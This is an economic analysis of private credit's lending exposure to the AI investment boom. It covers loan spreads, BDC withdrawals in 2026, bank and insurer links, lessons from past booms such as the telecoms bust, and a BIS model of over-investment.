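AI firms' loans are almost twice as large as other borrowers' loans, but the terms are otherwise nearly identical. The difference in spreads remained statistically insignificant after the economists controlled for the loan's size, length and security and the borrower's age and location.

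Lenders may be underpricing the risk of lending to AI firms. If they lose 40% of what they are owed in a default, an extra spread of 0.1 percentage points covers the losses from a yearly default rate only 0.25 percentage points higher. If AI firms are much more likely to fail than dental chains or software distributors, the extra spread should be larger.

The loans may also be no riskier than usual, because funds choose their borrowers. A manager who turns down the riskiest AI firms, or lends less relative to what a firm is worth, can reasonably charge the usual spread. The bulletin does not list borrowers' profits or existing debts among its controls, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

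More detailed records on software loans make underpricing somewhat more plausible. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren (2026), in *AI disruption in private credit*, found that spreads on BDC loans to software firms, other technology firms and everyone else had fallen and largely converged by late 2025. Spreads fell fastest on new loans and were lower at unlisted BDCs, which probably face less scrutiny from investors. Competition between lenders would explain why software firms were paying less just as their future revenue became harder to predict. Careful selection of borrowers does not easily explain this, though it could explain why different industries pay similar spreads.

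### Why the exposure figures differ

Estimates of private credit's exposure to AI range from 5% to over 20% because they count different borrowers and lenders.

| Share | Borrowers | Out of | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly 8% | AI, big data and cloud firms | all private credit | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| about 5% | AI, big data and cloud firms | the average fund's loans | Aldasoro and colleagues |
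| about 15% | AI and information technology firms | direct lending funds' portfolios | BIS |
| about 21% | software firms | BDC loans | Avalos and colleagues |
| about 19% | firms that rent out software by subscription | all direct loans | Avalos and colleagues |

The 8% and 5% figures are compatible if large funds lend a larger share of their money to AI firms than small funds do. For example, one fund might have lent $9 billion, 8.5% of it to AI firms, and another $1 billion, 1.5% of it to AI firms. The average of the two percentages is 5%, but AI firms would have received 7.8% of the total.

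The 5% is an average, and exposure is uneven across funds. Only about a fifth of private-credit funds make a loan to an AI firm in a given quarter. If the average covers all funds and the other four-fifths hold no AI loans, the funds that do lend to AI have about 25% of their money there. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the other funds may still hold older AI loans. Even so, an AI bust would damage some funds much more than the 5% average suggests.

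The 15% is higher than the 8% because it adds information technology firms, many of which sell ordinary software. The 15% is harder to reconcile with the 19% for subscription software, which should be only part of information technology. These two figures cover different groups of lenders, and a company that sells subscription software to hospitals may be listed under health care in one classification and under software in another.

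The Financial Stability Board cites an OECD finding that AI accounted for 34% of private-credit deals in 2025, far above Aldasoro and colleagues' estimate that AI firms received about 4% of that year's direct loans. AI loans are larger than average, so counting deals instead of dollars would lower AI's share and can't explain the gap. The OECD must be using a much broader definition of AI or a different set of deals.

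None of these percentages measures lending to data centres. A company that sells cloud accounting software can count as an AI firm in the PitchBook data, while a vehicle that owns a data centre may not. The Financial Stability Board's report includes a projection that private credit will supply $800 billion for AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2028. If that is roughly right, the largest exposure to an AI bust is still building up, and much of it may be missing from the records economists have studied most closely.

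### Losses from an AI bust and from AI's success

Private-credit funds can lose money whether AI disappoints or succeeds. If demand for computing power is weaker than expected, funds that lent to data centres and AI companies lose money. If AI does very well, it may take customers from software firms, causing losses for the funds that lent to them.

The second danger is easiest to see in BDCs, because they have to report their loans one by one to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Avalos and colleagues found that BDCs had lent about $115 billion to software firms. These firms used to look like ideal borrowers, since their customers paid every month and they needed little equipment. But AI tools may now do the same job for less, or make rival programs so easy to write that the firms have to cut their prices. About three-quarters of the BDCs' software lending is to firms that make products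 such as office and automation tools, which AI can replace most directly.

Less than 1% of these loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than in the rest of the BDCs' portfolios. But a firm can lose customers for a year or more before it misses a payment. Stock-market investors have been more worried than the payment record suggests. Software shares went from being more expensive relative to the wider technology sector when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to being cheaper by the end of 2025.

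Trouble at one software firm would now affect many lenders. Firms with at least seven BDC lenders accounted for less than a tenth of BDCs' software lending in 2015 and about 60% by the end of 2025. The five largest BDCs hold about 37% of the loans, so they would bear much of the loss. But BDCs borrow far less relative to their capital than banks do, and most of the loans they make are secured and first in line for repayment.

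The risk of an AI bust and the risk that successful AI harms software firms offset each other only slightly, because a lender gains little when its borrower does well. For example, if a fund has 8% of its portfolio in loans to AI firms and 20% in loans to software firms, and the affected loans lose a quarter of their value, an AI bust would cost it 2% of its portfolio and a collapse of software firms would cost it 5%. Holding both kinds of loan makes it less likely that the fund loses on everything at once, but software firms that might thrive during an AI bust would still repay only what they owe, so the fund would have no extra profit to cover its AI losses.

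Both losses could happen together. Very cheap AI would help new companies compete with software firms, and could also leave data centres earning less than their investors expected. Higher interest rates or a recession would hurt both groups of borrowers. The categories also overlap, since some of the cloud companies that PitchBook lists as AI firms may be selling software that AI can replace.

### Withdrawals in 2026

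Private-credit investors began withdrawing money in large numbers in early 2026, mostly because they feared that AI would succeed and hurt software firms. With Intelligence's *What is actually going on in BDC portfolios?* traces the withdrawals to a few high-profile bankruptcies, including those of the car-parts maker First Brands and the car-loan company Tricolor, and then to a sell-off in software loans. An exchange-traded fund that holds shares in listed business development companies (BDCs) fell 10.2% in the first quarter.

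The table shows redemption requests at four large non-traded funds. The figures come from AltsWire's *Private Credit Funds Face Rising Redemption Requests as Cliffwater Caps Withdrawals*, Bloomberg's *BlackRock $26 Billion Private Credit Fund Limits Withdrawals* (2026), and Moran's *Blue Owl Limits Client Redemptions After Surge in Withdrawal Requests* (2026).

| Fund | Share of the fund that investors asked to withdraw | What the manager did |
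|---|---|---|
| Blackstone's private-credit fund | 7.9% | Raised the limit from 5% to 7%, and met the rest with internal capital |
| BlackRock's HPS Corporate Lending Fund | 9.3% | Paid 5% |
| Blue Owl Credit Income Corp. | almost 22% | Paid 5% |
| Blue Owl Technology Income Corp. | nearly 41% | Paid 5% |

Investors in more than a dozen funds asked to withdraw about $13 billion in the quarter, and more than $4.6 billion of those requests went unmet, according to Bloomberg's *Trapped in Private Credit, Investors Wait to Pull Out $5 Billion* (2026). The $13 billion requested is less than 1% of private credit.

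Wang calculates in *BDC Redemption Requests Exceed 10% in Q2* that redemption requests at non-traded BDCs kept rising, from 9.67% of net assets in the first quarter to 11.12% in the second, and names exposure to software as the main reason. The requests were concentrated in some of the largest funds, and the median fund received requests for only 3.24% of its shares, which is below the usual limit.

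Withdrawal requests of 41% probably overstate how much money investors wanted to take out. Funds usually divide the permitted withdrawals in proportion to each investor's request. At Blue Owl's technology fund, an investor would have received about 12 cents for each dollar requested, so someone who needed $10,000 had a reason to ask for $80,000. The Financial Stability Board notes that enforcing withdrawal limits helped funds manage their cash but may also have encouraged more requests.

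As the BIS said, some funds had sold loans to return money to investors. In February, Blue Owl stopped regular withdrawals from a $1.6 billion fund, Blue Owl Capital Corp II, and began paying investors as it sold the fund's assets. InvestmentNews' *Blue Owl BDCs limit client buybacks after customers seek to cash out* reports that investors had come to doubt the value of many private loans, especially those to software firms.

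### From withdrawals to less lending

A fund can reduce lending to small companies without a fire sale. If its loans run for five years and fall due evenly, it gets back about 5% of them each quarter. If investors withdraw 5% a quarter and no new investors join, the repayments just cover the withdrawals and leave nothing for new loans. Avalos and colleagues note that, in practice, cash and repayments usually do not cover repeated withdrawals at the limit. The fund then has to borrow from a bank or sell loans.

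Selling may lower the value of loans that other funds hold. If one of seven BDCs sells its share of a software loan at 88 cents on the dollar, the other six will struggle to keep valuing theirs at 99. When they lower their valuations, more of their investors may want to leave. Such sales can move prices even in very large markets. The BIS's *High public debt and shifting financial markets* (2026), the second chapter of the annual report, describes how forced selling by funds serving pension schemes caused about half of the fall in British government bond prices that followed the government's budget announcement in 2022. Private loans have far fewer buyers than government bonds.

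Banks can also make a fund shrink. Many lend to a fund against a pool of its loans, up to a fixed fraction of the pool's value. Suppose a bank lends up to 65% of the value of a pool worth $1 billion, and the fund has borrowed the full $650 million. If the pool's value falls to $900 million, the limit falls to $585 million, and the fund has to repay $65 million or pledge more loans, even if no borrower has missed a payment.

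Some banks had already become stricter by the summer. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Banks Are Pulling Back* (2026) reports that major US banks were charging private-credit funds as much as 2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, compared with roughly 1.75 to 1.8 before. On $650 million of borrowing, the increase adds at most about $1.6 million a year. Banks were also tightening limits on how many software, technology and health-care loans they would accept in a pool, which could have a larger effect. If a bank stops counting $100 million of loans, the fund's borrowing limit falls by $65 million, as in the example above.

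Companies whose loans are about to fall due are the most likely to suffer. A sound manufacturer with a loan that runs until 2030 keeps its money whatever happens to the fund, but one whose loan falls due next spring needs a lender that is still lending. It might turn to a bank, but many private-credit borrowers have more debt than banks like. About 10% of the mid-sized companies in one sample cited by the Financial Stability Board did not earn enough cash to pay their interest, so even a small increase in borrowing costs could be too much for them. The BIS adds that smaller firms account for a large share of new jobs, so a shortage of credit could do more economic damage than the size of these loans suggests.

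Private-credit lending held steady during the pandemic in 2020, while sales of high-yield bonds fell sharply. This is somewhat reassuring, although governments were spending heavily at the time to keep companies alive. In another slump, closed-end funds could again lend money that their investors have already promised. Withdrawals put pressure mainly on non-traded BDCs, which hold only about a quarter of BDCs' software loans, or about $29 billion.

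As of May 2026, the Financial Stability Board's members had reported no system-wide stress. Investors could not always get their money back that spring, but this does not mean that sound companies were unable to borrow.

### Banks and insurers

Banks' direct exposure to private-credit funds looks small. The Financial Stability Board counted about $220 billion of loans and unused credit lines in data from its members, less than 0.5% of the banks' total assets. Estimates from commercial data range from $270 billion to $500 billion. Even twice the Board's figure would not be large for most banks, but the uncertainty is a problem for supervisors. A few banks are also much more exposed than the rest. In a Hong Kong Monetary Authority study of banks around the world, loans to private-credit lenders made up 0.2% of assets at the median banking group and 4.4% at the most exposed one.

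Banks also have good protection against losses on the loans themselves. The most common bank loan to a fund is a short-term advance secured on money that investors have promised but not yet paid in, so the bank relies mainly on pension funds and insurers for repayment. In the $1 billion pool example, the loans would have to lose 35% of their value before the bank lost anything. If 30% of the borrowers defaulted and lenders lost 40% of each defaulted loan, the pool would lose only 12%.

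A more realistic danger is that many customers ask a bank for money at the same time. A fund facing withdrawals draws on its credit line. Roughly half of the companies that borrow from private-credit funds also have a bank lender, usually with a credit line, and in a slump they draw on it too. The bank has to honour these credit lines, so it may lend less to new customers. This would affect some banks far more than others, since five of them account for 63% of US banks' loan commitments to BDCs.

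The bankruptcies of First Brands and Tricolor in 2025 were a small test of these links. Some banks had lent to the failed companies directly and also to funds that had lent to them, and several of the connections became clear only after the defaults. Lenders reported losses, but these did not seriously strain markets.

Relative to their size, insurers own more private credit than banks finance. It makes up an estimated 10% or so of North American life insurers' investments, against about 3% for other insurers. If those loans lost a tenth of their value, a life insurer with capital equal to 8% of its investments would lose an eighth of that capital, a painful loss but one it could survive. Insurers owned by private-equity firms may be more vulnerable, because they hold more complex securities and sometimes let their owners manage them. Small agencies rate many private loans, and some reports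 suggest that these ratings are too generous.

Locked-in capital protects a fund from withdrawals, but it can shift selling to other markets. An insurer that has committed money to a closed-end fund must pay when the manager calls for it, even in a crisis. The Financial Stability Board warns that investors might then have to sell assets that trade easily. For example, an insurer could sell a supermarket chain's bonds to fund a loan to a software company.

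The BIS's second chapter deals mainly with government debt, but it supports the broader point that banks and non-banks share risks. Recently, the cost of insuring a European bank's debt has moved more closely with the cost of insuring its government's debt when the bank has larger exposures to non-banks. This finding does not measure how a private-credit slump would affect a bank.

The same chapter points to a difficulty for central banks. In many countries, funds and other non-banks cannot borrow from the central bank, so when non-banks are at the centre of a crisis, it has to buy assets. It can buy government bonds quickly and in huge amounts, but a loan to a mid-sized software company is rarely traded and takes time to value. A central bank would probably have to lend to ordinary banks instead and hope that they passed the money on to the funds or their borrowers.

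## Past investment booms: what happened to growth and defaults when they ended

The BIS compares the AI boom with four earlier ones: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. It argues that in each case a real technological advance attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and that investment then reversed, "inducing economy-wide recessions". In its one-paragraph account, the BIS cites a 1960 study for its canal data but no study of what caused the recessions. It also does not say who defaulted in each case or whether other borrowers lost access to loans.

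### Canals, railways and electricity

The canal boom in the BIS's data took place in the United States. State governments such as Pennsylvania and Indiana borrowed most of the money by selling bonds, many to British investors. A banking panic struck in 1837, but the states kept borrowing and digging, and construction collapsed only after a second crisis in 1839. By 1842 eight states and the territory of Florida had defaulted, though some had borrowed for banks and railways rather than canals.

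These defaults hurt at least one sound borrower, the US federal government. It had not defaulted and owed very little, but in 1842 it failed to sell its own bonds in Europe.

Canal building ended after the panic of 1837, so its end cannot have caused the panic. In *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969), the economic historian Peter Temin traced the panic largely to Britain, where the Bank of England had raised interest rates and the price of cotton had fallen. Another historian, John Joseph Wallis, gives state borrowing a larger role in the crisis of 1839, which began the longer slump.

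Shareholders paid for most of Britain's railways. They typically put down a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, which the companies called in as they built. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and shareholders lost heavily, but few of the large railway companies defaulted. The firms that failed in the financial crisis of 1847 were mostly grain merchants and other trading houses, along with some banks.

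Credit did dry up that October, until the government allowed the Bank of England to exceed its legal limit on issuing notes. Historians usually blame bad harvests, which forced Britain to import grain and pay for some of it in gold. They add that railway instalments were also draining money from other uses. Railway construction was then at its height and fell only afterwards, so railway companies were competing with merchants for money, much as AI companies selling bonds competed with other borrowers in October 2026.

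Electricity companies in the 1920s sold bonds and shares to the public, often through holding companies that controlled many local utilities with little money of their own. The best-known group, which Samuel Insull had built from Chicago, collapsed in 1932, in the third year of the Great Depression. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), blamed the Depression's depth mainly on waves of bank failures and a shrinking money supply. Many small businesses and farmers lost their lender when the local bank closed. Overinvestment in power stations explains little of this severe credit freeze.

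The investment busts probably made these three slumps worse, but bank failures, harvests and interest rates caused much of the damage, so "inducing" is too strong a word.

### The telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002

The dotcom boom is a better guide, mainly because the telephone and cable companies that built its networks had borrowed money. Most dotcom companies had raised money from shareholders, so lenders had little to lose when those companies failed.

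Greenspan (2002), then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said in his speech *World Finance and Risk Management* that telecoms firms worldwide had borrowed more than $1 trillion between 1998 and 2001. Some of the money paid for fibre-optic cable, and European firms spent heavily on licences for third-generation mobile phones. Lenders thought the loans were prudent because the borrowers' share prices were so high that a company short of cash could sell shares to repay its debt. When share prices collapsed, the companies lost this way of raising money just when they needed it.

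Goswami reports that American telecoms companies also laid about 80 million miles of fibre, an estimated 85 to 95% of which was unused at the peak. That share overstates the waste, because companies deliberately laid spare strands, which cost much less than digging the trench. The surplus still took about a decade to absorb.

AI companies have no such surplus yet. In Northern Virginia, the largest American market for data centres, less than 1% of rentable space was empty in 2024. Goswami adds that companies outside the technology industry often use well under half the capacity of the AI chips they own, so the shortage is not universal.

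#### Defaults and recoveries

The table shows defaults on American high-yield bonds. *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003) gives the figures for 2000 to 2002, and the following year's report, *Defaults and Returns in the High Yield Market*, gives those for 2003.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds that defaulted | $30.3bn | $63.6bn | $96.9bn | $38.5bn |
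| Share of all high-yield bonds | 5.1% | 9.8% | 12.8% | 4.7% |

Telecoms and other communications companies accounted for 55% of the defaulted debt in 2001 and 52% in 2002. Their bonds were worth about 16 cents on the dollar just after default, compared with about 25 cents for all defaulted bonds in 2002 and a historical median of about 39. On those figures, holders of American communications bonds lost roughly $70 billion in two years. In Europe, 40% of high-yield bonds defaulted in 2002, and telecoms companies had issued over 90% of them.

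WorldCom raised these numbers considerably. The long-distance telephone company, whose accounts were fraudulent, lost its investment-grade rating in May 2002 and defaulted within two months. Altman and Bana put its defaulted bonds at about $30 billion, while Moody's counted just over $23 billion, according to Investment Executive. Without WorldCom, the default rate for 2002 would have been 9.3%, still close to the previous record of 10.3% in 1991.

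The default rate began to rise in 1999, about two years before the recession, and kept rising after the recession ended. Altman and Bana blame lax lending standards between 1996 and 1998. The rating agency Standard & Poor's found that 76% of the bonds that defaulted in 2001 were issued between 1997 and 1999, according to Treasury & Risk's *bond defaults go global* (2001). If AI debt followed the same pattern, the large bond sales of 2025 and 2026 would produce most of their defaults between about 2027 and 2030. The low number of defaults so far is therefore weak evidence that the debt is sound.

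#### Suppliers that lent to their customers

Some of the biggest lenders in the boom were equipment makers. Euromoney's *Vendor finance* names Nortel, Alcatel, Lucent and Siemens, which offered generous credit to new and established telephone companies and built up billions of dollars of long-term loans.

Treasury & Risk (2002) reports that sales staff at Lucent, a network equipment maker, ignored warnings about customers' credit because investors liked revenue that grew by more than 10% a year. Lucent could still sell to customers that could not pay by lending them the money. When customers such as the broadband company Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost both the loans and the future orders.

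Lucent's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) shows that the company set aside $2.2 billion in its 2001 financial year and $1.3 billion in 2002 for bad debts and loans to customers. By September 2002 it had reserves of $950 million against the $1.1 billion that customers had drawn under its financing programme, so it expected to lose about 86% of that money. Nortel, its Canadian rival, added $767 million to its provisions for unpaid bills and customer loans in one quarter of 2001, according to Internet News' *Nortel Posts Huge Loss*.

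Yet bad loans were the smaller part of Lucent's trouble. American fixed-line telephone companies cut their capital spending by about 40%, and Lucent's revenue fell by 57% in two years, with drops of 26% in 2001 and 42% in 2002. A supplier that had never lent to its customers would still have lost most of those sales. Lucent lost $14.2 billion from continuing operations in 2001, several times what it set aside for customers who might not pay. Restructuring and write-downs cost it $10.2 billion. Lucent's case supports the third link in the BIS's chain, in which suppliers get into trouble because orders stop.

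Investors could not easily see these loans in advance. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that equipment makers recorded them in many different ways, and quotes a researcher who wanted regulators to require clearer disclosure. The BIS makes much the same complaint about circular financing today.

#### Banks and other borrowers

Banks lost money but stayed sound. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Regulatory Agencies Find Adversely Rated Syndicated Loans Continue to Increase* (2002) gives the 2002 results of American regulators' annual review of large loans shared by several lenders. Examiners found serious weaknesses in 27% of lending commitments to telecoms and cable companies, up from 4% a year earlier. They rated a record $19.6 billion of commitments across all industries as losses, 39% of it in telecoms and cable.

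American banks held 45% of the shared loans but had only 27% of the losses. Foreign banks also held 45% of the loans and had 46% of the losses, while non-banks held 10% of the loans and had 27% of the losses. The regulators concluded that strong earnings and capital had allowed American banks to absorb their losses without the disruption of the early 1990s. Greenspan (2002) also described the banks as "quite healthy" in *Banking*.

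In his London speech, Greenspan said credit default swaps and similar instruments had helped by moving losses from banks to insurers and pension funds. He added that these markets had not yet been through a widespread slump, which came in 2008.

Companies outside telecoms did find credit scarcer. In the regulators' data, shared lending commitments to all other industries fell by 8% in a year, compared with 17% for telecoms and cable. Sales of new high-yield bonds fell by about a quarter, from $88.2 billion in 2001 to $65.6 billion in 2002. Some of these declines reflect weaker demand, since companies borrow less in a slump, so the figures do not show how many companies were refused credit.

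Bond yields show lenders' caution more clearly. Borrowing was expensive in 2002, but the market was well short of a freeze. At the end of the year, bonds rated BBB yielded 3.05 percentage points more than ten-year government bonds, the widest gap Altman and Bana had seen. The gap for high-yield bonds had reached about ten points in September. But government bonds yielded only 3.8%, so a typical BBB company could still borrow at about 6.9%. Altman and Bana called the high-yield market's decline "orderly", and investors in that market earned more than 30% in 2003.

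Rating agencies cut $158.5 billion of American bonds to junk in 2002, equal to about 21% of the high-yield market. If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, its $117 billion of bonds would be about 6 to 8% of today's high-yield market, assuming that market is worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. High-yield investors have therefore absorbed a larger wave of downgrades relative to the size of the market, although they demanded very high yields at the time.

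Low interest rates cushioned the American economy. The Federal Reserve cut its benchmark rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and Greenspan regarded household borrowing against homes as critical to keeping up consumer spending. Similar relief may not be available soon, since the Federal Reserve was raising rates in autumn 2026. If a company paid the BBB spread of late 2002 on top of October 2026 government bond yields, it would borrow at about 8.3%.

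### What lenders recover from fibre and chips

Lenders who have to sell used AI chips might recover less than those who financed fibre, because the chips may be out of date within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades. But fibre's long life did little for telecoms creditors, because a cable has little resale value when most of the cables beside it are unused.

The table separates the effect of age from the effect of a surplus. In each case, a borrower buys equipment for $1 billion, borrowing $700 million towards the price. The borrower repays a fifth of the loan each year and defaults after two years, still owing $420 million. The equipment loses value evenly over its life, and a slump then cuts its resale price further.

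| Equipment | Value after two years without a slump | Lender recovers if the slump halves the price | Lender recovers if the slump cuts the price by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre with a 25-year life | $920m | everything | 22 cents per dollar |
| Chips with a six-year life | $667m | 79 cents | 16 cents |
| Chips with a three-year life | $333m | 40 cents | 8 cents |

How long the equipment lasts matters a lot to lenders in a moderate slump, but in a severe glut every lender does badly. Telecoms bondholders were in an even weaker position than these lenders because many had no claim on specific equipment. Across all industries in 2002, the median secured senior bond was worth about 53 cents on the dollar after default, while unsecured senior bonds averaged about 22 cents.

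Chips make up much of what lenders are financing. Aldasoro and colleagues use the rule of thumb that computing equipment accounts for three-quarters of the cost of a new data centre and the building for one quarter. The building and its power connection stay useful longer, but a buyer would have to pay for new equipment.

Because chips age quickly, a surplus of them would soon shrink. Telecoms companies could use old fibre for many years before they needed more, but cloud companies would have to replace their chips much sooner, so equipment orders could recover within a few years. That recovery would help a chip maker with plenty of cash, but it would come too late for a lender whose borrower had already defaulted. It would not help building contractors either, since new chips can often go into existing buildings.

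### The size of the boom and growth afterwards

In the January bulletin, which uses data up to mid-2025, AI investment is about 1% of US output, or half the rise in IT investment during the dotcom boom. By Furman's later figure of 2.5%, which excludes chip factories, the AI boom has moved closer in size to the dotcom boom.

Both are small next to some other booms. Relative to the economy, Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of the 2000s were each more than five times as large as the AI boom was in mid-2025. Goswami puts Britain's railway mania on a similar scale to AI investment, but it was probably larger. A common estimate is that railway building reached nearly 7% of British national income in 1847.

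Aldasoro and colleagues also measured what happened to growth when booms ended. They took growth in the year after each boom and subtracted average growth during it. On average, growth was more than one percentage point slower. The graph lists seven booms, but one is the current AI boom, so the average rests on six:

- oil in the United States, 1974 to 1981
- commercial property in Japan, 1984 to 1991
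- information technology in the United States, 1994 to 2000
- oil in the United States, 2003 to 2014
- oil in Canada, 2004 to 2012
- mining in Australia, 2005 to 2012

The dotcom boom was small relative to the economy, but the slowdown that followed it was the largest of the six. American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1994 to 2000 and was about 1% in 2001. A single large slowdown can considerably raise an average of six. If growth slowed by three points after one boom and by 0.8 points after each of the other five, the average slowdown would be almost 1.2 points.

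The method is also likely to show a slowdown because growth is usually faster than normal during a boom, so a return to normal counts as one. In the American case, a return to 3% growth would have accounted for about one of the three points. The calculation also doesn't separate the effect of a boom ending from other causes. The oil boom that ended in 1981 was followed by a deep recession, but the Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates very high to bring down inflation.

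Three of the six booms ended without a recession in the following year: Australian mining, Canadian oil and the second American oil boom. The outcomes in the bulletin are therefore milder than those in the June chapter, where every boom led to a recession. The dotcom boom is the only earlier episode that appears in both documents.

Aldasoro and colleagues also compared growth over the five years after each boom with growth during it, and found little evidence of a lasting improvement. The comparison does not cover the very long run. Cheap bandwidth after the telecoms bust made later internet businesses possible, but many of them developed more than five years later, and in other countries too.

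### The June report's graph of booms

The June chapter's graph shows each boom as a multiple of its starting level, but the lines measure very different things, so the AI boom may not be as exceptionally fast as it looks.

| Boom | What the line measures | Starting year |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | US spending on canal construction | 1835 |
| Railways | Real investment in Great Britain | 1843 |
| "Roaring 20s" | All US private fixed investment | 1921 |
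| Dotcom | US private investment in information-processing equipment and software | 1995 |
| AI | Capital spending by hyperscalers | 2023 |

The line for the 1920s includes houses, shops and factories as well as power stations, and a line this broad can make a boom in one technology look small. Suppose a country invests $100 billion a year, of which $5 billion goes on a new technology. If spending on the technology quadruples and everything else stays the same, total investment rises to $115 billion. A line for the technology alone would climb from 1 to 4, while a line for all investment would reach only 1.15.

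The AI line is narrower still, because it follows a few of the largest spenders. A similar line for the 1840s would track the most ambitious railway companies and would rise much faster than British investment as a whole. The canal line is the closest match, since it also covers a single kind of project. The AI line includes data centres that hyperscalers build around the world, while the other lines each cover one country. Its last point shows the companies' planned spending for 2026.

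The graph shows that investment in the earlier episodes rose for several years and then fell, but it cannot show that AI investment is growing faster than investment in railways or electricity did.

### How much a few chosen booms can show

The BIS describes its four booms as ones that attracted more capital than returns could justify. That description excludes booms that paid off, so the list makes the outlook gloomier than a full record would. Goswami counts mobile internet and cloud computing among earlier technology booms, and neither ended in a recession. If there had been 12 large technology booms and four had ended badly, a list of only those four would make a bad ending look certain when the true rate was one in three.

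Some recessions would also have followed the end of a boom by chance. The United States had five recessions between 1972 and 2002, or about one every six years. If they started at random at that rate, the chance of one starting within three years of any given date would be roughly 40%.

The old cases are more useful as evidence about credit. Many sound borrowers lost access to loans in 1847 and the early 1930s, when banks were failing or central banks were slow to lend. In 2002 the losses on telecoms debt were very large, but banks had enough capital and the Federal Reserve was cutting rates, so credit became more expensive but remained available. On this evidence, the condition of the lenders matters at least as much as the size of the boom.

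## Economic models and official scenarios: how large the damage could be

Few past booms are comparable to this one, so economists also build models of what a bust would do. The model closest to the BIS warning covers only the AI sector. The June chapter's graph of the investment race is based on it, and Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul set it out in July in a BIS working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published scenarios for world growth. The model and the scenarios measure different losses, because a dollar lost by an AI firm does not necessarily reduce world output by a dollar.

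### A textbook contest

A standard economics example, much simpler than the BIS model, shows why competing firms can spend too much. Five firms compete for a prize of $1 trillion, which represents the profits from dominating the AI market. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

Each firm ends up spending $160 billion. Its one-in-five chance of winning the prize is worth $200 billion on average, so it expects a profit of $40 billion. Spending another $10 billion would raise its chance from 20% to just under 21%, which would add only $9.9 billion to its expected winnings. Spending $10 billion less would lower its expected winnings by about $10.1 billion. So no firm has a reason to change its spending.

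Together the firms have spent $800 billion on a prize that would have existed anyway. If each had spent $16 billion, each firm's chance of winning would have been the same, and its expected profit would have been $184 billion. But an agreement to spend so little would not last, because a firm that broke it by spending $160 billion would have a 71% chance of winning.

With *n* firms and a prize of *V*, each firm spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Two firms together spend half the prize, five spend four-fifths and ten spend nine-tenths, so the group's total profit falls as more firms compete.

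If the prize halves after the firms have spent their money, each firm's chance of winning is worth $100 billion, so each loses $60 billion on average and the group loses $300 billion. If the firms had known in advance that the prize would be $500 billion, each would have spent $80 billion and expected a profit of $20 billion.

Individual firms' results differ widely from the average. The winner of the smaller prize still comes out $340 billion ahead, while the other four each lose $160 billion. They would lose the same amount if the prize kept its full value. A lender to one of them could therefore lose money even if AI was profitable for the sector as a whole, unless the borrower could repay the loan from another business.

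### How much over-investment the BIS model finds

Rungcharoenkitkul models the AI boom as a contest over time for a few dominant positions. The firms, which include hyperscalers and AI labs, can pay for their investment with debt and by taking stakes in one another. Unlike spending in the textbook contest, their investment produces something useful, so some of it is worthwhile for society. Rungcharoenkitkul asks how far the race pushes investment beyond the worthwhile amount.

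He finds that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount under what he calls a conservative baseline. They invest around three times the efficient amount if demand is less elastic, meaning that customers respond less to lower prices.

Demand matters this much because it determines whether a new data centre attracts new business or takes existing business from competitors. Suppose five equal firms together sell $1 trillion of computing power a year, and one doubles its capacity. The price has to fall until customers use all the added supply. The table shows the result if a 1% price cut raises use by about 2%, and if by about 1.1%.

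| | Use rises 2% per 1% price cut | Use rises 1.1% per 1% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Price | −9% | −15% |
| Revenue of the firm that expands | +$165bn | +$139bn |
| Revenue of its four rivals | −$70bn | −$122bn |
| Revenue of the whole sector | +$95bn | +$17bn |

If the extra capacity costs $100 billion a year, the firm gains by building it in both cases, but the sector as a whole loses $5 billion in one case and $83 billion in the other. Customers get cheaper computing power, so part of the sector's loss is a gain for them.

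The evidence on demand for AI is mixed but leans towards the milder case. Use has so far grown faster than prices have fallen at Amazon and Anthropic. But better models also attracted customers, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from lower prices. Demand may also become less elastic once companies have automated the easiest tasks.

A sector can invest 1.5 times the efficient amount and still make a profit if the technology turns out well, so the ratio is not a forecast of losses. In the model, the boom can last only if AI proves highly productive.

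### Why firms commit early and borrow

Firms in the model also rush to invest, because whoever invests first gets a head start. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that this rush makes a bust more likely.

A data centre costs $16 billion. It would be worth $30 billion if demand for AI turned out strong and $8 billion if demand turned out weak, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A firm that builds now makes $3 billion on average. A firm without rivals would do better to wait and build only if demand was strong, making $14 billion half the time, or $7 billion on average.

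Waiting is less attractive when a firm has rivals. If they build first and sign up the best customers, a data centre built later might be worth only $18 billion even with strong demand. Waiting then earns the firm $1 billion on average, so it builds now, and so do its rivals. If demand is weak, they all lose $8 billion at once, whereas firms that had waited would have lost nothing.

Debt can make building even more attractive to shareholders. Suppose the firm borrows $10 billion of the $16 billion and, for simplicity, pays no interest. If demand is weak, the lenders take over a data centre worth $8 billion and lose $2 billion, while the shareholders lose the $6 billion they put in. If demand is strong, the shareholders keep $20 billion after repaying the loan. Their average profit rises from $3 billion to $4 billion, and the extra billion comes from the lenders.

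Lenders can offset their loss when demand is weak by charging $2 billion of interest when it is strong. If they charge too little, the temptation returns. This adds to the significance of the January bulletin's finding that private lenders charged AI firms about the same spread as other borrowers. Rungcharoenkitkul cites a 1986 article in which the economists James Brander and Tracy Lewis described how debt makes competing firms more aggressive.

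Circular stakes also speed up investment, because a hyperscaler and a lab can both expand before outside customers have paid for anything.

### Fire sales

A fire sale is a forced sale that pushes an asset's price below its normal value. In a 1992 article that Rungcharoenkitkul also cites, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why specialised equipment is prone to fire sales. The buyers who could make best use of it are other firms in the same industry, which tend to be short of money at the same time as the seller.

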